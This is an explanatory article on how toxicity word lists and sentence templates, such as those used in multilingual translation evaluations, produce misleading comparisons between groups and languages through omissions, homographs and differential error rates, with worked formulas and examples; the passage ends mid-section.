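# Measuring toxicity with word lists and sentence templates: how missing and ambiguous words distort comparisons between groups

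## What word lists and templates measure, and where they are used

Toxicity measurement estimates how much of a body of text is abusive, hateful or obscene. Engineers apply it to text used to train language models and to the output of chatbots and translation systems. One of the cheapest methods uses a word list, or lexicon, and marks a text as toxic if it contains any of the list's entries, which are words or short phrases. Researchers often pair the list with templates, which are fixed sentence frames with slots, such as "I am a [descriptor] [noun]", where the descriptor is a word or phrase that names a group or a trait. A program fills the slots, the system under test answers or translates the sentence, and the output counts as toxic if it contains an entry from the list.

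Word lists and templates are usually used to calculate a toxicity rate for each group, so that people can compare the groups. For example, they can compare whether a translation system adds more insults to sentences about gay people than to sentences about old people, or more in Yoruba than in Catalan. Anyone can check a word list to see why a sentence was flagged, and lists exist for some 200 languages. But a list can miss more abuse aimed at one group than at another, or raise more false alarms, which makes the rates differ for reasons unrelated to the system.

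### What list makers count as toxic

Toxicity has no agreed definition. *Translate, then Detect* (2025), a comparison of methods for classifying toxic text across languages, notes that most evaluation datasets use "toxicity", "abusive or offensive language" and "hate speech" almost interchangeably, although hate speech usually means an attack on a specific group. *Omnilingual MT* (2026), the report on a translation system for 1,600 languages, counts as toxic any profanity and any language that may incite hate, violence or abuse against a person or a group. Under this definition, toxicity can depend on vocabulary, as with profanity, or on what a whole sentence says, as with incitement.

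The best-known multilingual word lists came with *No Language Left Behind* (2022), the report on a translation system for 200 languages. Costa-jussà, Smith and colleagues (2022) write in *Toxicity in Multilingual Machine Translation at Scale* that the lists contain profanities, common insults, pornographic terms, common hate speech terms, some words that bullies use, and some names for body parts associated with sexual activity. The boundaries between these categories are loose. For example, *Seamless* (2023), a report on speech translation, classifies slurs as profanities.

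Word lists can flag harmless sentences and miss toxic ones. *ReSeTOX* (2023), which presents a method for reducing toxicity in translations, separates strings that are toxic in any context from strings such as "tits" and "prick", which are toxic only in some. It also describes as a "huge shortcoming" that lists cannot detect toxicity that uses no listed word. For example, one of the templates Costa-jussà and colleagues use to generate test sentences is "I hate [plural noun phrase].", and the phrases that fill it include "disabled parents". Most readers would call the resulting sentence hateful, but the English list flagged none of the 472,991 English source sentences.

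Word lists also flag text that isn't toxic. *MuTox* (2024), which presents a dataset of speech with human toxicity labels, checked the English list entry by entry. Of the 110 listed words found in the data, only 59 had more than 40% of their hits labeled toxic. "Stupid" and "fool" produced many hits, but few were toxic, while hits for variants of "fuck" and "shit" were toxic more than 80% of the time. The reliability of a flag can therefore vary widely depending on which word triggered it.

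### One sentence through the procedure

Costa-jussà and colleagues drew their sentences from HolisticBias, a dataset that combines templates, nouns and nearly 600 descriptors. The descriptors fall into 13 axes, such as sexual orientation, ability and body type. For example, inserting "chubby" into the template "I love being [descriptor]." produces "I love being chubby."

The translation system under test rendered this in French as "J'adore être une grosse chatte." *Grosse* means fat or big. *Chatte* means a female cat or, vulgarly, "pussy", and nothing in the English corresponds to it. A program then compares the French sentence with the French list. It matches an entry only if there is a space, punctuation or the edge of the sentence on each side, so "ass" does not match "bass" or "assistant". The program finds *chatte* and flags it. Because the English source contained no toxic word, the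 flag counts as added toxicity, which means toxicity that is in the translation but not in the source sentence.

The program repeats this for every sentence and then computes

detected rate for a group = flagged sentences about the group ÷ all sentences about the group.

A sentence with one mild insult counts as much in this fraction as a sentence with four slurs. Researchers want to know the true rate, the share of sentences that are toxic by their chosen definition, but the procedure does not measure it. Costa-jussà and colleagues ran the procedure for 164 languages and obtained detected rates between 0% and 5%.

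Flag rates can also be measured without templates. In *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026) selected ordinary sentences that mention a gender or a regional origin from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. They ran word lists and other filters over these sentences and computed the flag rate for each group mentioned. Natural text is closer to what filters process in practice, but sentences about different groups also differ in topic.

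### Three comparisons under one word

"Toxicity by group" can mean comparing texts by the people they mention, the people who wrote them, or the language they are in.

HolisticBias and the Common Crawl audit both compare groups of people mentioned in text. The word list and the language are the same for every group, but the words that tend to appear around each group's name differ. A list with many sexual terms will flag a sentence about sexual health even if the sentence insults no one.

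A comparison of authors tests whether the method treats equally harmless writing by different people alike. The main difficulty is reclaimed use, the non-derogatory use of a slur by members of the group it targets. Stranisci and colleagues cite earlier work in which harm-detection systems misclassified slurs that queer speakers use for themselves, and performed worst on texts by the communities they were supposed to protect. Templates cannot test for this problem because a program composes the sentences. "I am a disabled parent" is phrased as a disabled person's statement, but it does not reflect how disabled parents write.

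Each language has its own word list, so comparing languages means measuring toxicity with different lists. When Costa-jussà and colleagues found more added toxicity in some languages than in others, they suggested that the cause could be the quality of the translation model or differences in how sensitive the lists are. The rates alone are not enough to tell these explanations apart. A study may report all these comparisons side by side, but evidence that a list is fair in one of them does not show that it is fair in the others.

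### Four measures of error

Suppose that someone reads 1,000 texts, decides which are toxic, and then runs a word list over them. The numbers here are invented.

| | Toxic | Not toxic | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 60 | 45 | 105 |
| Not flagged | 40 | 855 | 895 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

Suppose a word list flags 60 of 100 toxic texts and 45 of 900 non-toxic texts. *Sensitivity*, also called recall, is the share of toxic texts that the list flags, 60 of 100, or 60%. *Specificity* is the share of non-toxic texts that it does not flag, 855 of 900, or 95%. The *false positive rate* is one minus specificity, or 5%. *Precision* is the share of flagged texts that are toxic, 60 of 105, or about 57%. The *false omission rate* is the share of unflagged texts that are toxic, 40 of 895, or about 4.5%.

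The detected rate in this example (10.5%) is close to the true rate (10%), even though the list misclassified 85 texts, because the false alarms happen to roughly offset the misses. A plausible detected rate is therefore weak evidence that the list works.

Precision and the false omission rate also depend on how common toxicity is. If sensitivity stays at 60% and specificity at 95%, but only 20 of the 1,000 texts are toxic, the list flags 12 toxic texts and 49 harmless ones. Precision drops to about 20% and the false omission rate to under 1%, even though the list is the same. Anyone who compares precision between two groups needs to know whether toxicity is equally common in both.

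The published names of these measures may not match their usual formulas, so the calculations need checking. Costa-jussà and colleagues define the false positive rate as the share of flagged sentences that are harmless, which is one minus precision. This gives 43% in the table above, compared with 5% under the usual definition. Their false negative rate is the share of toxic sentences among the unflagged ones they checked, which is a false omission rate. This is 4.5% in the table, although the list misses 40% of the toxic texts.

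### How entries fail

An *omission* is a toxic word, word form or spelling that the list lacks. Omissions lower sensitivity. For example, if a list contains "bastard" but not "bastards", the whole-word rule does not flag "those bastards".

*Inconsistent coverage* means that a list omits words more often for some groups or languages than for others. The List of Dirty, Naughty, Obscene and Otherwise Bad Words (LDNOOBW), a public collection, has 403 entries for English and 14 for Filipino, according to *Getting Your Indices in a Row* (Altemir Mariñas, Sternfeld and colleagues, 2025). *ylmmcl at Multilingual Text Detoxification 2025* (2025) describes another collection, which ranges from 133 entries for Hindi to 140,517 for Russian. Length is only a rough guide to sensitivity, because listing every inflected form makes a list longer without covering more words.

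Coverage can also be uneven within one language. Stranisci and colleagues tested an English slur list, derived from the Hatebase database, that focuses on racist and misogynist terms and has no terms aimed at transgender people. Among sentences flagged by at least one of their four filters, this list flagged 3.5% of those mentioning transgender people and 5.7% of those mentioning cisgender people. A list of sexual vocabulary flagged 76.8% and 48.5% of the same sentences, respectively, so which group appeared to attract more toxic language depended on the list used.

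*Homographs* are unrelated words that share a spelling. For example, a list entry for "ass" the body part also matches "the ass carried the water", which is about the animal. Searching text in several languages produces more of these false matches. Altemir Mariñas and colleagues searched training data of Apertus, an open Swiss language model, for LDNOOBW entries. The three most common French entries were *con*, *péter* and *bitte*, which together had 189.6 million matches. All three are vulgar or slangy in French, but *con* also means "with" in Spanish and Italian, and *bitte* means "please" in German. The search software converted text to lower case and removed accents, so *péter* ("to fart") also matched the name Peter. Such false matches probably account for a good part of the total.

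A *polysemous word* has several related senses, only some of them toxic. Costa-jussà and colleagues gave their human checkers the example "You should feel nothing but a small prick", which a nurse might say. Including homographs and polysemous words in a word list lowers its specificity, but deleting them lowers its sensitivity, because the list then misses them when they are used as insults.

In the ethics statement of their 2022 study, Costa-jussà and colleagues acknowledged that word lists and templates can introduce bias through "omissions, inconsistencies or ambiguities caused by homographs or polysemous terms". They added that large multilingual sets, most of which began as translations of an English list, can also be biased by translation errors, English-centred content, and too narrow a range of cultural backgrounds among the translators. They also warned that their conversational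 sentences could not measure added toxicity in other kinds of text, such as translated biographies.

### Where lists remain in use

*A Survey of Toxicity Detection and Mitigation Strategies for Multilingual Language Models* (2026) describes classifiers, which are models trained on labelled examples to judge a whole text, as a frequent way to score the output of language models. Word lists have lasted longest in evaluations that cover many languages. *Omnilingual MT* names only two examples of detectors that reach less-resourced languages: ETOX, which searches for listed words, and MuTox, a classifier. Each covers 200 languages. *Omnilingual MT* instead measured added toxicity in its own systems with a new classifier meant for 1,600 languages, though annotated test data existed for only 30 of them.

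Developers still use word lists to filter training data because the lists take little compute to run. Gold, Schwirjow and colleagues (2026), in *From Data to Device*, built a German and English model for mobile phones and filtered its web text with the German and English LDNOOBW lists. They removed a text only when more than 0.5% of its words were profane, to keep documents with an isolated match. A 1,000-word page with five listed words therefore stays in the data, but a page of fewer than 200 words is removed if it contains even one. Other recent projects used classifiers instead. *The Common Pile v0.1* (2025), a corpus of openly licensed text, used two. Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues (2025) report in *Democratizing Open and Compliant LLMs for Global Language Environments* that the Apertus developers trained classifiers for nine languages, although the model's data spans 1,811.

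Word lists can also be used to search data without necessarily removing the matches. Altemir Mariñas and colleagues indexed 8.6 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) of the Apertus data so that auditors could look up any term and read it in context. The top English hits from LDNOOBW were "sex", "sexual" and "sexually", and the team concluded that deleting such general words everywhere would severely damage a model. Research on newer methods uses lists too. The system in *ylmmcl at Multilingual Text Detoxification 2025* uses one to guide the rewriting of toxic sentences. In *IF-GUIDE*, Coalson, Bae and colleagues (2025) used dictionary filtering as a baseline for their own technique and noted that keyword methods often miss subtle, context-dependent toxicity.

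Finally, a word list can select the texts that a slower method then examines. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) reports results for this approach, applied to hazardous knowledge rather than toxicity. A blocklist alone removed 9.36% of the documents in the last stage of training. When a classifier reviewed the documents the blocklist had flagged, the share removed fell to 4.96%.

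## How detection errors become a false difference between groups

A word list flags toxic texts that contain one of its entries, and it also flags harmless texts that happen to contain one. The detected rate adds the two together:

detected rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate).

The first product is the share of all texts that are toxic and flagged, and the second is the share that are harmless but flagged. For the invented example of 1,000 texts above, the formula gives 0.60 × 0.10 + 0.05 × 0.90 = 0.105, which is the 10.5% in the table.

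The formula also applies to things other than words. Edwards, Zivich and colleagues (2026) derive it for medical tests in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*. Computer scientists who estimate how common a category is call the uncorrected detected rate "classify and count", and *A Comparative Evaluation of Quantification Methods* (2021) gives the same equation for it.

For any pair of error rates, the detected rate equals the true rate at only one value of the true rate. *Continuous Sweep for Binary Quantification Learning* (2023) gives that value, which works out to the false positive rate divided by the sum of the false positive rate and the share of toxic texts missed. With the numbers above, it is 0.05 ÷ (0.05 + 0.40), or about 11%. The invented list looked accurate because the true rate, 10%, happened to be close to 11%. If only 2% of the texts were toxic, the same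 list would flag 6.1%, about three times the true rate. If 40% were toxic, it would flag only 27%.

### Equal errors shrink a difference, unequal errors can invent one

Suppose that a list has the same sensitivity and specificity for two groups. Rearranging the formula gives

detected rate = (1 − specificity) + (sensitivity + specificity − 1) × true rate.

The first term is the same for both groups, so it disappears when one detected rate is subtracted from the other:

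difference in detected rates = (sensitivity + specificity − 1) × difference in true rates.

At 60% sensitivity and 95% specificity, the multiplier is 0.55. True rates of 20% and 10% become detected rates of 16% and 10.5%, so the more toxic group still has the higher detected rate, but the difference shrinks from 10 points to 5.5. If the list flagged toxic and harmless texts at the same rate, the multiplier would be zero and, as Edwards and colleagues point out, the detected rate would contain no information about the true rate.

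*Differential error* means that sensitivity or specificity differs between the groups. The first term then no longer cancels, and a gap can appear between groups whose texts are equally toxic. If both have the same true rate,

false gap between A and B = (sensitivity of A − sensitivity of B) × true rate + (false positive rate of A − false positive rate of B) × (1 − true rate).

The invented cases below keep sensitivity at 60% for everyone and change only the true rates and the false positive rates.

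| Effect on the comparison | True rate, A and B | False positive rate, A and B | Detected rate, A and B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real difference shrinks | 2% and 1% | 0.5% and 0.5% | 1.7% and 1.1% |
| False difference appears | 1% and 1% | 0.5% and 1.5% | 1.1% and 2.1% |
| Real difference disappears | 2% and 1% | 0.5% and 1.1% | 1.7% and 1.7% |
| Real difference reverses | 2% and 1% | 0.5% and 1.5% | 1.7% and 2.1% |

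Someone who sees only the last column can't tell a false difference from a real one. Using the same list for both groups doesn't make the errors equal. A slur list without terms aimed at transgender people, like the one Stranisci and colleagues tested, has lower sensitivity for abuse of that group.

### Why false positives dominate when toxicity is rare

The formula for the false gap multiplies the difference in sensitivity by the share of texts that are toxic, and the difference in false positive rates by the share that are not. When 1% of texts are toxic, a one-point difference in false positive rates therefore changes the gap 99 times as much as a one-point difference in sensitivity.

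In the table's second case, both groups have a true rate of 1% and the list has a sensitivity of 60% for each, so correct flags add 0.6 points to each detected rate. False positive rates of 0.5% and 1.5% add about another 0.5 and 1.5 points. The detected rates are therefore about 1.1% and 2.1%, and one group appears to attract almost twice as much toxicity as the other. The list's specificity, which is the usual summary, still looks excellent for both groups, at 99.5% and 98.5%.

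Now suppose the false positive rate is 0.5% for both groups, but the list catches 90% of the toxic texts about one group and only 30% of those about the other. The detected rates are then 1.4% and 0.8%, a smaller gap than a one-point difference in false positive rates produced. When toxicity is rare, a few harmless words that often appear near one group's name can affect the comparison more than dozens of missing slurs. Missing slurs still matter for other purposes, such as protecting the group they target from abuse.

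Edwards and colleagues give a medical example of the same problem. In a survey in East Africa, 12 of 225 pregnant participants (5.3%) tested positive on a rapid HIV test. In a separate validation study, the test's sensitivity was about 94% and its specificity about 97%. With those error rates, the best estimate of the true prevalence is 2.4%, which implies that more than half of the positive results were false. The estimate is very uncertain because the specificity was measured on only 32 uninfected people. A low detected rate is hard to interpret unless the specificity is known very precisely.

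Evaluations of translation systems usually fall in this range. When detected rates are at most 5%, as in the study by Costa-jussà and colleagues, a difference of one or two percentage points in false positive rates could account for much of the variation between languages.

### The same comments in many languages

The 2022 report *No Language Left Behind* tested word lists for different languages on nearly the same content. The team took English comments, already labeled by human annotators, from a public competition on detecting toxic comments run by Jigsaw, a Google unit. It kept comments of fewer than 600 characters and 100 words, and 13.8% of these had at least one toxic label. It then translated the comments into the other languages with its own system and counted a comment as toxic if it contained at least one entry from that language's word list.

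The report gives error rates for English, for French, and on average for all languages the system translated into reasonably well, as measured by an automatic quality score. It doesn't give detected rates, but we can calculate them from the formula.

| | Sensitivity | False positive rate | Detected rate (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| English originals | 71.4% | 6.6% | 15.5% |
| French translations | 63.6% | 6.7% | 14.6% |
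| Average over languages | 22.8% | 2.6% | 5.4% |

For English, the calculation is 0.714 × 0.138 + 0.066 × 0.862 = 0.155. The false positive rates here follow the usual definition, since the English rate and sensitivity imply that 63% of English flags are correct, close to the published precision of 62.8%.

English comments would seem almost three times as toxic as comments in the average language if judged by the detected rates alone, even though the comments are the same. The difference in sensitivity accounts for 6.7 points of the gap of about 10 points, and the difference in false positive rates accounts for 3.4. French and English differ by only one point, so the method is more misleading for some pairs of languages than for others.

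Unequal lists could also hide a very large real difference. If 64% of the comments in some language were toxic, and its list had the average error rates, the list would flag 15.5% of all comments. That language would appear as toxic as English, where the true rate was 13.8%.

The report acknowledges that translation can change how toxic a comment is, which weakens the comparison. The labels describe the English originals. If the system turned an insult into something polite, the test still counts the translation as toxic and records a miss when it contains no listed word. Some of the low sensitivity therefore comes from the translation system rather than the lists, and the true rate of toxicity in the translated comments may be below 13.8%. The team used translations because it had no labeled comments in 200 languages.

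However, softened insults probably don't explain the whole gap. Even if translation had removed all toxicity, a list with the English false positive rate would still flag 6.6% of the comments, but the average list flagged only 5.4%. Translation may also have removed listed words from harmless comments, so this comparison doesn't show how much each cause contributes. According to the report, the weakest results, including those for Hindi, Kannada and Telugu, also arose because the software did not always divide those languages' scripts into words correctly.

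A stricter rule makes individual flags more trustworthy but worsens the comparison between languages. Requiring two different entries in a comment raised precision from 62.8% to 88.1% in English and from 56% to 76% on average. But sensitivity fell to 19.7% in English and 3.2% on average. The detected rates became about 3.1% in English and less than 0.5% on average, which made English seem more than six times as toxic.

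The team also tried to make toxicity rates in its training data comparable across languages. For each language other than English, it subtracted the rate detected in a translation of the Christian Bible, reasoning that the Bible's content should be about equally toxic in every language. According to the formula, if the list produces false positives equally often in the Bible and in the other text, the subtraction removes them. It leaves the difference in true rates between that text and the Bible, multiplied by (sensitivity + specificity − 1) for that language. The multiplier is 0.57 for French and 0.20 for the average language, so text that is 5 points more toxic than the Bible would score 2.8 points in French and 1.0 in the average language. The assumption of equal false positive rates is also doubtful, because film subtitles, one of the sources the team measured, use very different vocabulary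 from the Bible.

Classifiers can also produce false differences between languages, and English does not always score as the most toxic. *Toxic Bias* (2023) reports that Perspective API, Jigsaw's widely used toxicity classifier, scores German text as more toxic than comparable text in other languages. In a small controlled test, *From One to Many* (2024) translated 50 hateful sentences with Google Translate and checked the Portuguese versions by hand. Perspective scored 34 of the 50 higher in Portuguese than in English.

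### When a ratio between groups is safe

Researchers often report one group's rate as a multiple of another's, perhaps hoping that errors will cancel. They do cancel if the list never flags harmless text and has the same sensitivity for both groups, because each group's detected rate is then sensitivity × true rate, and the sensitivity drops out of the ratio.

*Addressing Bias in Responder Analysis of Patient-Reported Outcomes* (Cappelleri and Chambers, 2021) illustrates this with a hypothetical drug trial in which 80% of treated patients and 40% of untreated patients improve. With perfect specificity, the ratio stays at 2 even if the questionnaire detects only half of the improvements. With perfect sensitivity and 95% specificity, the ratio falls only slightly, to 1.88, because improvement is common in both groups. If the true rates were 2% and 1%, the same sensitivity and specificity would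 give a ratio of only 1.16, because most positive answers in both groups would be false.

Ii, Hiro and Nakazuru (2022), in *Use of diagnostic likelihood ratio of outcome to evaluate misclassification bias*, give a general formula for groups with equal errors. It depends on L, which is sensitivity divided by the false positive rate:

detected ratio = true ratio + (1 − true ratio) ÷ (true rate in the comparison group × (L − 1) + 1).

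For the English list in the translated-comments test, L is 0.714 ÷ 0.066, or about 10.8. If the true rate doubles from 13.8% to 27.6%, the detected ratio is 1.58. If it doubles from 1% to 2%, the detected ratio is 1.09, which a reader would probably dismiss as negligible. The same list can therefore make a doubling look large in a corpus of angry comments, where toxicity is common, and trivial in encyclopedia articles, where it is rare.

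Distortions of this size also occur in real data. Cappelleri and Chambers reanalyzed a trial of sildenafil (Viagra) in which 48% of treated men and 14% of men on placebo counted as having recovered normal function, a ratio of 3.5. The questionnaire had a specificity of 88%, so about 13 of the 16 apparent recoveries on placebo were probably false. The corrected ratio was almost 19. That figure is imprecise because it rests on an estimated two or three true recoveries in the placebo group, but the uncorrected ratio was clearly far too low.

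When sensitivity differs between groups, the measured ratio between them is wrong even with perfect specificity. It is then off by exactly the ratio of the two sensitivities, so if a list catches 60% of the abuse of one group and 30% of the abuse of another, the measured ratio is twice the true one. *Addressing misclassification bias in vaccine effectiveness studies with an application to Covid-19* found in simulations that the direction of the error depended on whether the test detected more cases among vaccinated or unvaccinated people. Even a specificity of 99% made the vaccine look noticeably less effective in every scenario.

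Shanmugam and Pierson (2021), in *Quantifying inequality in underreported medical conditions*, developed a method for estimating the ratio between groups' rates without knowing how many cases go undetected. Their main example was intimate partner violence. Doctors are thought to diagnose only about a quarter of cases, with the share varying between racial groups. They also applied the method to 400,000 news comments and estimated the highest rates of toxicity in comments that mention transgender, Black, Muslim or homosexual people.

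The method assumes that there are no false positives, that every true case within a group is equally likely to be detected, and that cases with the same observable features are equally likely to be true cases, whichever group they concern. Word lists violate all three assumptions. More than a third of the English flags in the translated-comments test were false. A list catches all abuse that uses its entries and no other abuse, so true cases within a group are not equally likely to be detected. Reclaimed slurs violate the last assumption, because the same word can be an insult in one group's texts and a friendly label in another's.

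### Why precision does not carry over to a new corpus

Human checkers often read only the flagged texts, since few texts need reading that way, and report precision, which falls as toxicity becomes rarer, as in the invented example:

precision = sensitivity × true rate ÷ detected rate.

The English list had a precision of 63% in the translated-comments test. With the same sensitivity and specificity, its precision would drop to about 10% in a corpus where 1% of comments are toxic.

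*SeamlessM4T* (2023), the report on an earlier system in the Seamless series of speech translators, used word lists to find added toxicity and then had people check the flags. For translations out of English, 97–98% of the flags were correct on HolisticBias, the template dataset. On FLEURS, a benchmark of general sentences read aloud, 81–84% of the flags were false. Checking the lists only on templates would therefore have greatly overstated their accuracy on general sentences.

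Costa-jussà and colleagues found a similar drop in precision. On HolisticBias, fewer than 1% of the flags were false in five of the eight languages they checked, though the share was 35.8% in Western Persian and 59.2% in Simplified Chinese. On FLORES-200, a set of general sentences for testing translation, they confirmed only four toxic items in Kinyarwanda, one in Simplified Chinese and none in the other languages. With so few toxic items, even a few false flags sharply reduce precision.

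Sensitivity and specificity are more likely to carry over, because neither is calculated from the true rate. They can still change, since a list's false positives depend on what the harmless texts are about. In *Calibrate-Extrapolate*, Wu and Resnick (2024) argue that which quantities should stay stable depends on how the labels arise. If a writer decides to be abusive and then chooses the words, the vocabulary of abusive texts can stay the same while abuse becomes more common, and sensitivity and specificity carry over. If the text comes first and readers then judge it, the chance that a text with a given score is toxic may be the stable quantity, although this needs a further assumption. For a word list, that chance is the precision among flagged texts and the false omission rate among the rest.

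Both descriptions seem plausible for toxicity, and choosing the wrong one can produce a large error. In one of Wu and Resnick's simulations with a weak classifier, the true rate was 60%, but the wrong assumption gave an estimate of 24%. In another, the true rate was 33% and the estimate was 98%. The errors were much smaller with a strong classifier, which gave estimates of 53% and 63% under the wrong assumption when the true rates were about 60%. Many word lists are fairly weak classifiers, with a sensitivity near 23%.

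Wu and Resnick compared news comments on three platforms, collecting human labels separately for each platform and using them to adjust Perspective's scores. They estimated that 12.9% of comments were toxic on YouTube, 9.4% on Twitter/X and 7.8% on Reddit. These estimates are easier to defend than raw flag rates because they don't depend on the classifier making the same errors on every platform.

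### Errors that follow the group

Social scientists have long studied measurements whose errors depend on who is being measured. *Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2019) applied this work to fairness in computer systems. It distinguishes a *construct*, the abstract property being measured, from its *operationalization*, the procedure used to measure it. Here toxicity is the construct, and the presence of a listed word is the operationalization.

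One of their examples is height. Errors made with a ruler tend to average out over many measurements, but errors in the heights listed on dating websites don't, because men and women both exaggerate, and men do so more often and by more. Collecting a million profiles would give a more precise estimate of the difference between men and women, but the estimate would still be wrong. Similarly, templates can generate hundreds of thousands of sentences, which can make a gap caused by a single ambiguous word statistically significant.

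Jacobs and Wallach also describe tests of whether a procedure measures what it should. A procedure has *content validity* if it covers the whole construct, which a word list fails to do when it misses abuse that uses no listed word. It has *discriminant validity* if it does not pick up something else. They cite a model that US hospitals used to select patients for extra care. The model predicted the cost of care as a stand-in for need, and because Black patients had received less care for the same needs, only 18% of the patients it selected were Black. A list full of sexual terms has a similar flaw if it measures how often people discuss sex and the result is reported as toxicity.

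"Equally accurate for both groups" can mean different things. *Error-rate balance* requires the same sensitivity and specificity for each group, while *predictive parity* requires the same precision. The two definitions conflicted in the debate over COMPAS, a tool that US courts use to predict reoffending, and later work proved that such a tool can't satisfy both when the true rates differ. An auditor who looked only at precision would call a list biased whenever toxicity was rarer in one group, even if its error rates were identical for both. Error-rate balance is more useful for comparing detected rates because it guarantees that the more toxic group will have the higher detected rate, provided the list works better than chance.

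TeBlunthuis, Hase and Chan (2023), in *Misclassification in Automated Content Analysis Causes Bias in Regression*, show that ignoring such errors can distort results. They compared Perspective's labels from November 2022 with human labels on 448,000 news comments. Perspective was right 92% of the time, but it wrongly flagged comments more often when they disclosed a racial or ethnic identity, though the correlation was small (about 0.12). Even so, comments with more likes appeared slightly less toxic in a statistical model based on Perspective's labels, while the same model based on human labels showed no such relationship.

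TeBlunthuis and colleagues explain that classification errors can do more than weaken a result, except in simple models where the errors are unrelated to the other variables. Many researchers believe otherwise, and so conclude that any difference they find must be real. In one of the simulations, a classifier with 74% accuracy made errors that depended on the outcome under study, and the estimated effect had the opposite sign to the true one. TeBlunthuis and colleagues focus on trained classifiers but state that the argument also applies to dictionaries, the social-science name for word lists.

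Precision and recall for the whole dataset do not reveal this problem, because an overall figure can hide opposite errors in two groups. Of the 48 studies that TeBlunthuis and colleagues reviewed, 85% reported such measures, 19% stated that misclassification might affect their results, and one corrected for it. *Benchmark Illusion* (2026) states that estimates are unbiased only if the errors average zero within every combination of the variables that the study uses. In a comparison of toxicity rates, false alarms and misses would therefore have to cancel out within each group.

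Newer labeling methods still have this problem. *Large Language Model Hacking* (Baumann, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) used 18 language models to label texts for 37 social-science tasks and tested 2,361 hypotheses, many of them about differences between groups. Labels from the best models led to a wrong conclusion for about 31% of the hypotheses. Missed differences were more common than false ones, and some of the differences found had the wrong size or direction. Errors were most common near the usual threshold for statistical significance, where the error rate approached 70%.

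## Choosing a list and finding what it misses

A fair comparison between groups or languages needs a list that catches about the same share of the abuse in each. Published lists rarely come with an estimate of that share, so anyone choosing one has to find out who wrote it and why, and then test it on texts like the ones they want to compare.

### How translators built Toxicity-200

The Toxicity-200 lists, released with *No Language Left Behind*, began as a single list in English, mostly American English. Professional translators produced the other lists from it. Nearly all of them worked directly from English, but the Luxembourgish list was translated through German and the Asturian list through Spanish.

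The translators worked under two sets of instructions. For most of the languages in FLORES-101, an earlier translation benchmark, the team reused lists from a previous project. Its translators saw the English words without definitions or parts of speech, but they could add as many local terms, inflected forms and respellings as they liked. Many of their additions match no known dictionary form, which makes these lists hard to check.

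For the remaining languages, the team gave translators a more detailed form that included each word's part of speech, its register (such as slang or formal) and links to definitions of its toxic sense. Translators could enter inflected forms and replace an ambiguous word with a short phrase. They could also suggest up to about forty common toxic terms that have no English equivalent, not counting inflected forms.

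This difference affects comparisons between languages. The languages that joined after FLORES-101 mostly have little digital text, and their translators had less freedom to add local terms of abuse. If their lists prove less sensitive, the cap on additions may be part of the reason. The team noted that unlimited suggestions add noise, but limits leave out toxic words missing from the English list.

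Some translators also introduced errors by trying to supply an equivalent for every English entry, even where their language had none. The team later added a one-hour training session and asked translators to say first whether an equivalent existed.

Under both sets of instructions, translators struggled to decide whether certain words were slurs, especially racial slurs and slurs against LGBTQ people. The team suggests this was because it was sometimes hard to find translators from diverse backgrounds who would accept the work, and because translators from outside a community may hesitate over words that the community has reclaimed. For less-resourced languages, there were few translators to choose from, so a list could reflect one person's view of what is offensive. Comparisons between groups depend heavily on slurs, so leaving them off a list can seriously distort the results.

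The finished lists range from 36 to 6,078 entries, with a median of 143 and a mean of 271. Heavily inflected languages such as Czech (2,534 entries) and Polish (2,004) pull up the mean. The English noun "idiot" has two forms, singular and plural, while the Czech noun *idiot* has about ten because its ending changes with its role in the sentence. If every insult followed this pattern, 2,500 Czech entries would cover about 250 insults, and an English list would need only 500 entries to cover the same number.

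Counting dictionary words rather than entries makes it easier to compare the lengths of word lists. By either count, a list of 36 entries is short for one that has to cover everything from profanity to hate speech.

### Lists made for search suggestions and for slurs

Developers often filter training data with LDNOOBW, a public collection from the stock-image company Shutterstock. According to the notes for *Our List of Dirty, Naughty, Obscene, and Otherwise Bad Words*, Shutterstock uses it for a narrower purpose, to filter search suggestions and recommendations. The company chooses words by asking "What wouldn't we want to suggest that people look at?", and it acknowledges that the answer is subjective and varies between cultures and languages. Someone applying this test would readily include a general sexual term, even though it may insult no one, but could more easily overlook a slur that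 nobody would type into an image search.

A follow-up collection, *List-of-Dirty-Naughty-Obscene-and-Otherwise-Bad-Words_V2*, merges word lists from around the web into more than 50,000 words in 75 languages. It states that nobody maintains the original any more and that native speakers still need to review the merged lists. Merging lists probably raises sensitivity, but it also brings in each source's mistakes.

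Other lexicons focus on hate speech. Hatebase's *The Platform* describes a vocabulary based on nationality, ethnicity, religion, gender, sexual orientation, disability and class, with data for more than 95 languages. Lists derived from this vocabulary may not cover all of these categories. The one that Stranisci and colleagues tested had no terms aimed at transgender people. Hatebase retired in 2022 and withdrew the interface that let other programs use its data, although its website remains as an archive.

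Weaponized Words is a similar lexicon that researchers still use. Altemir Mariñas and colleagues say it covers more than 137 languages, but only research teams that apply for access can use it, and they aren't allowed to publish its entries. Readers of a study that uses it therefore can't look up which word caused a flag, which removes one of the main advantages of a word list.

Altemir Mariñas and colleagues ran both collections over the same training data in four languages.

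| | Entries, LDNOOBW | Entries, Weaponized Words | Flagged documents, LDNOOBW | Flagged documents, Weaponized Words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 403 | 592 | 661.6 million | 1,245.8 million |
| French | 91 | 44 | 202.5 million | 16.8 million |
| Italian | 168 | 21 | 18.5 million | 1.6 million |
| German | 66 | 31 | 14.9 million | 9.9 million |

These are counts rather than rates, and they depend partly on how much text the data contains in each language. That amount is the same for both lists, so it can't explain why their results differ. Italian has about 1.2 times as many flagged documents as German with LDNOOBW, but about a sixth as many with Weaponized Words. Switching lists therefore changes the ratio between the two languages almost eightfold.

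Neither list gives a reliable ranking. False matches such as *con* inflate the French count for LDNOOBW, and the most common matches for Weaponized Words include *mourir* and *sterben*, the ordinary French and German words for dying. The table also shows that a lexicon can cover many languages but have few entries for some of them. The lexicon for 137 languages has only 21 entries for Italian.

### Toxic language that the list does not contain

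Missing word forms are the easiest omissions to fix, and the only kind that Costa-jussà and colleagues looked for when they checked unflagged translations in 2022. For each of eight languages, reviewers read up to 300 unflagged sentences of the kinds most likely to contain toxicity. They counted a sentence as a miss only if it contained another form of a listed word, and had instructions to ignore sentences they found toxic for any other reason.

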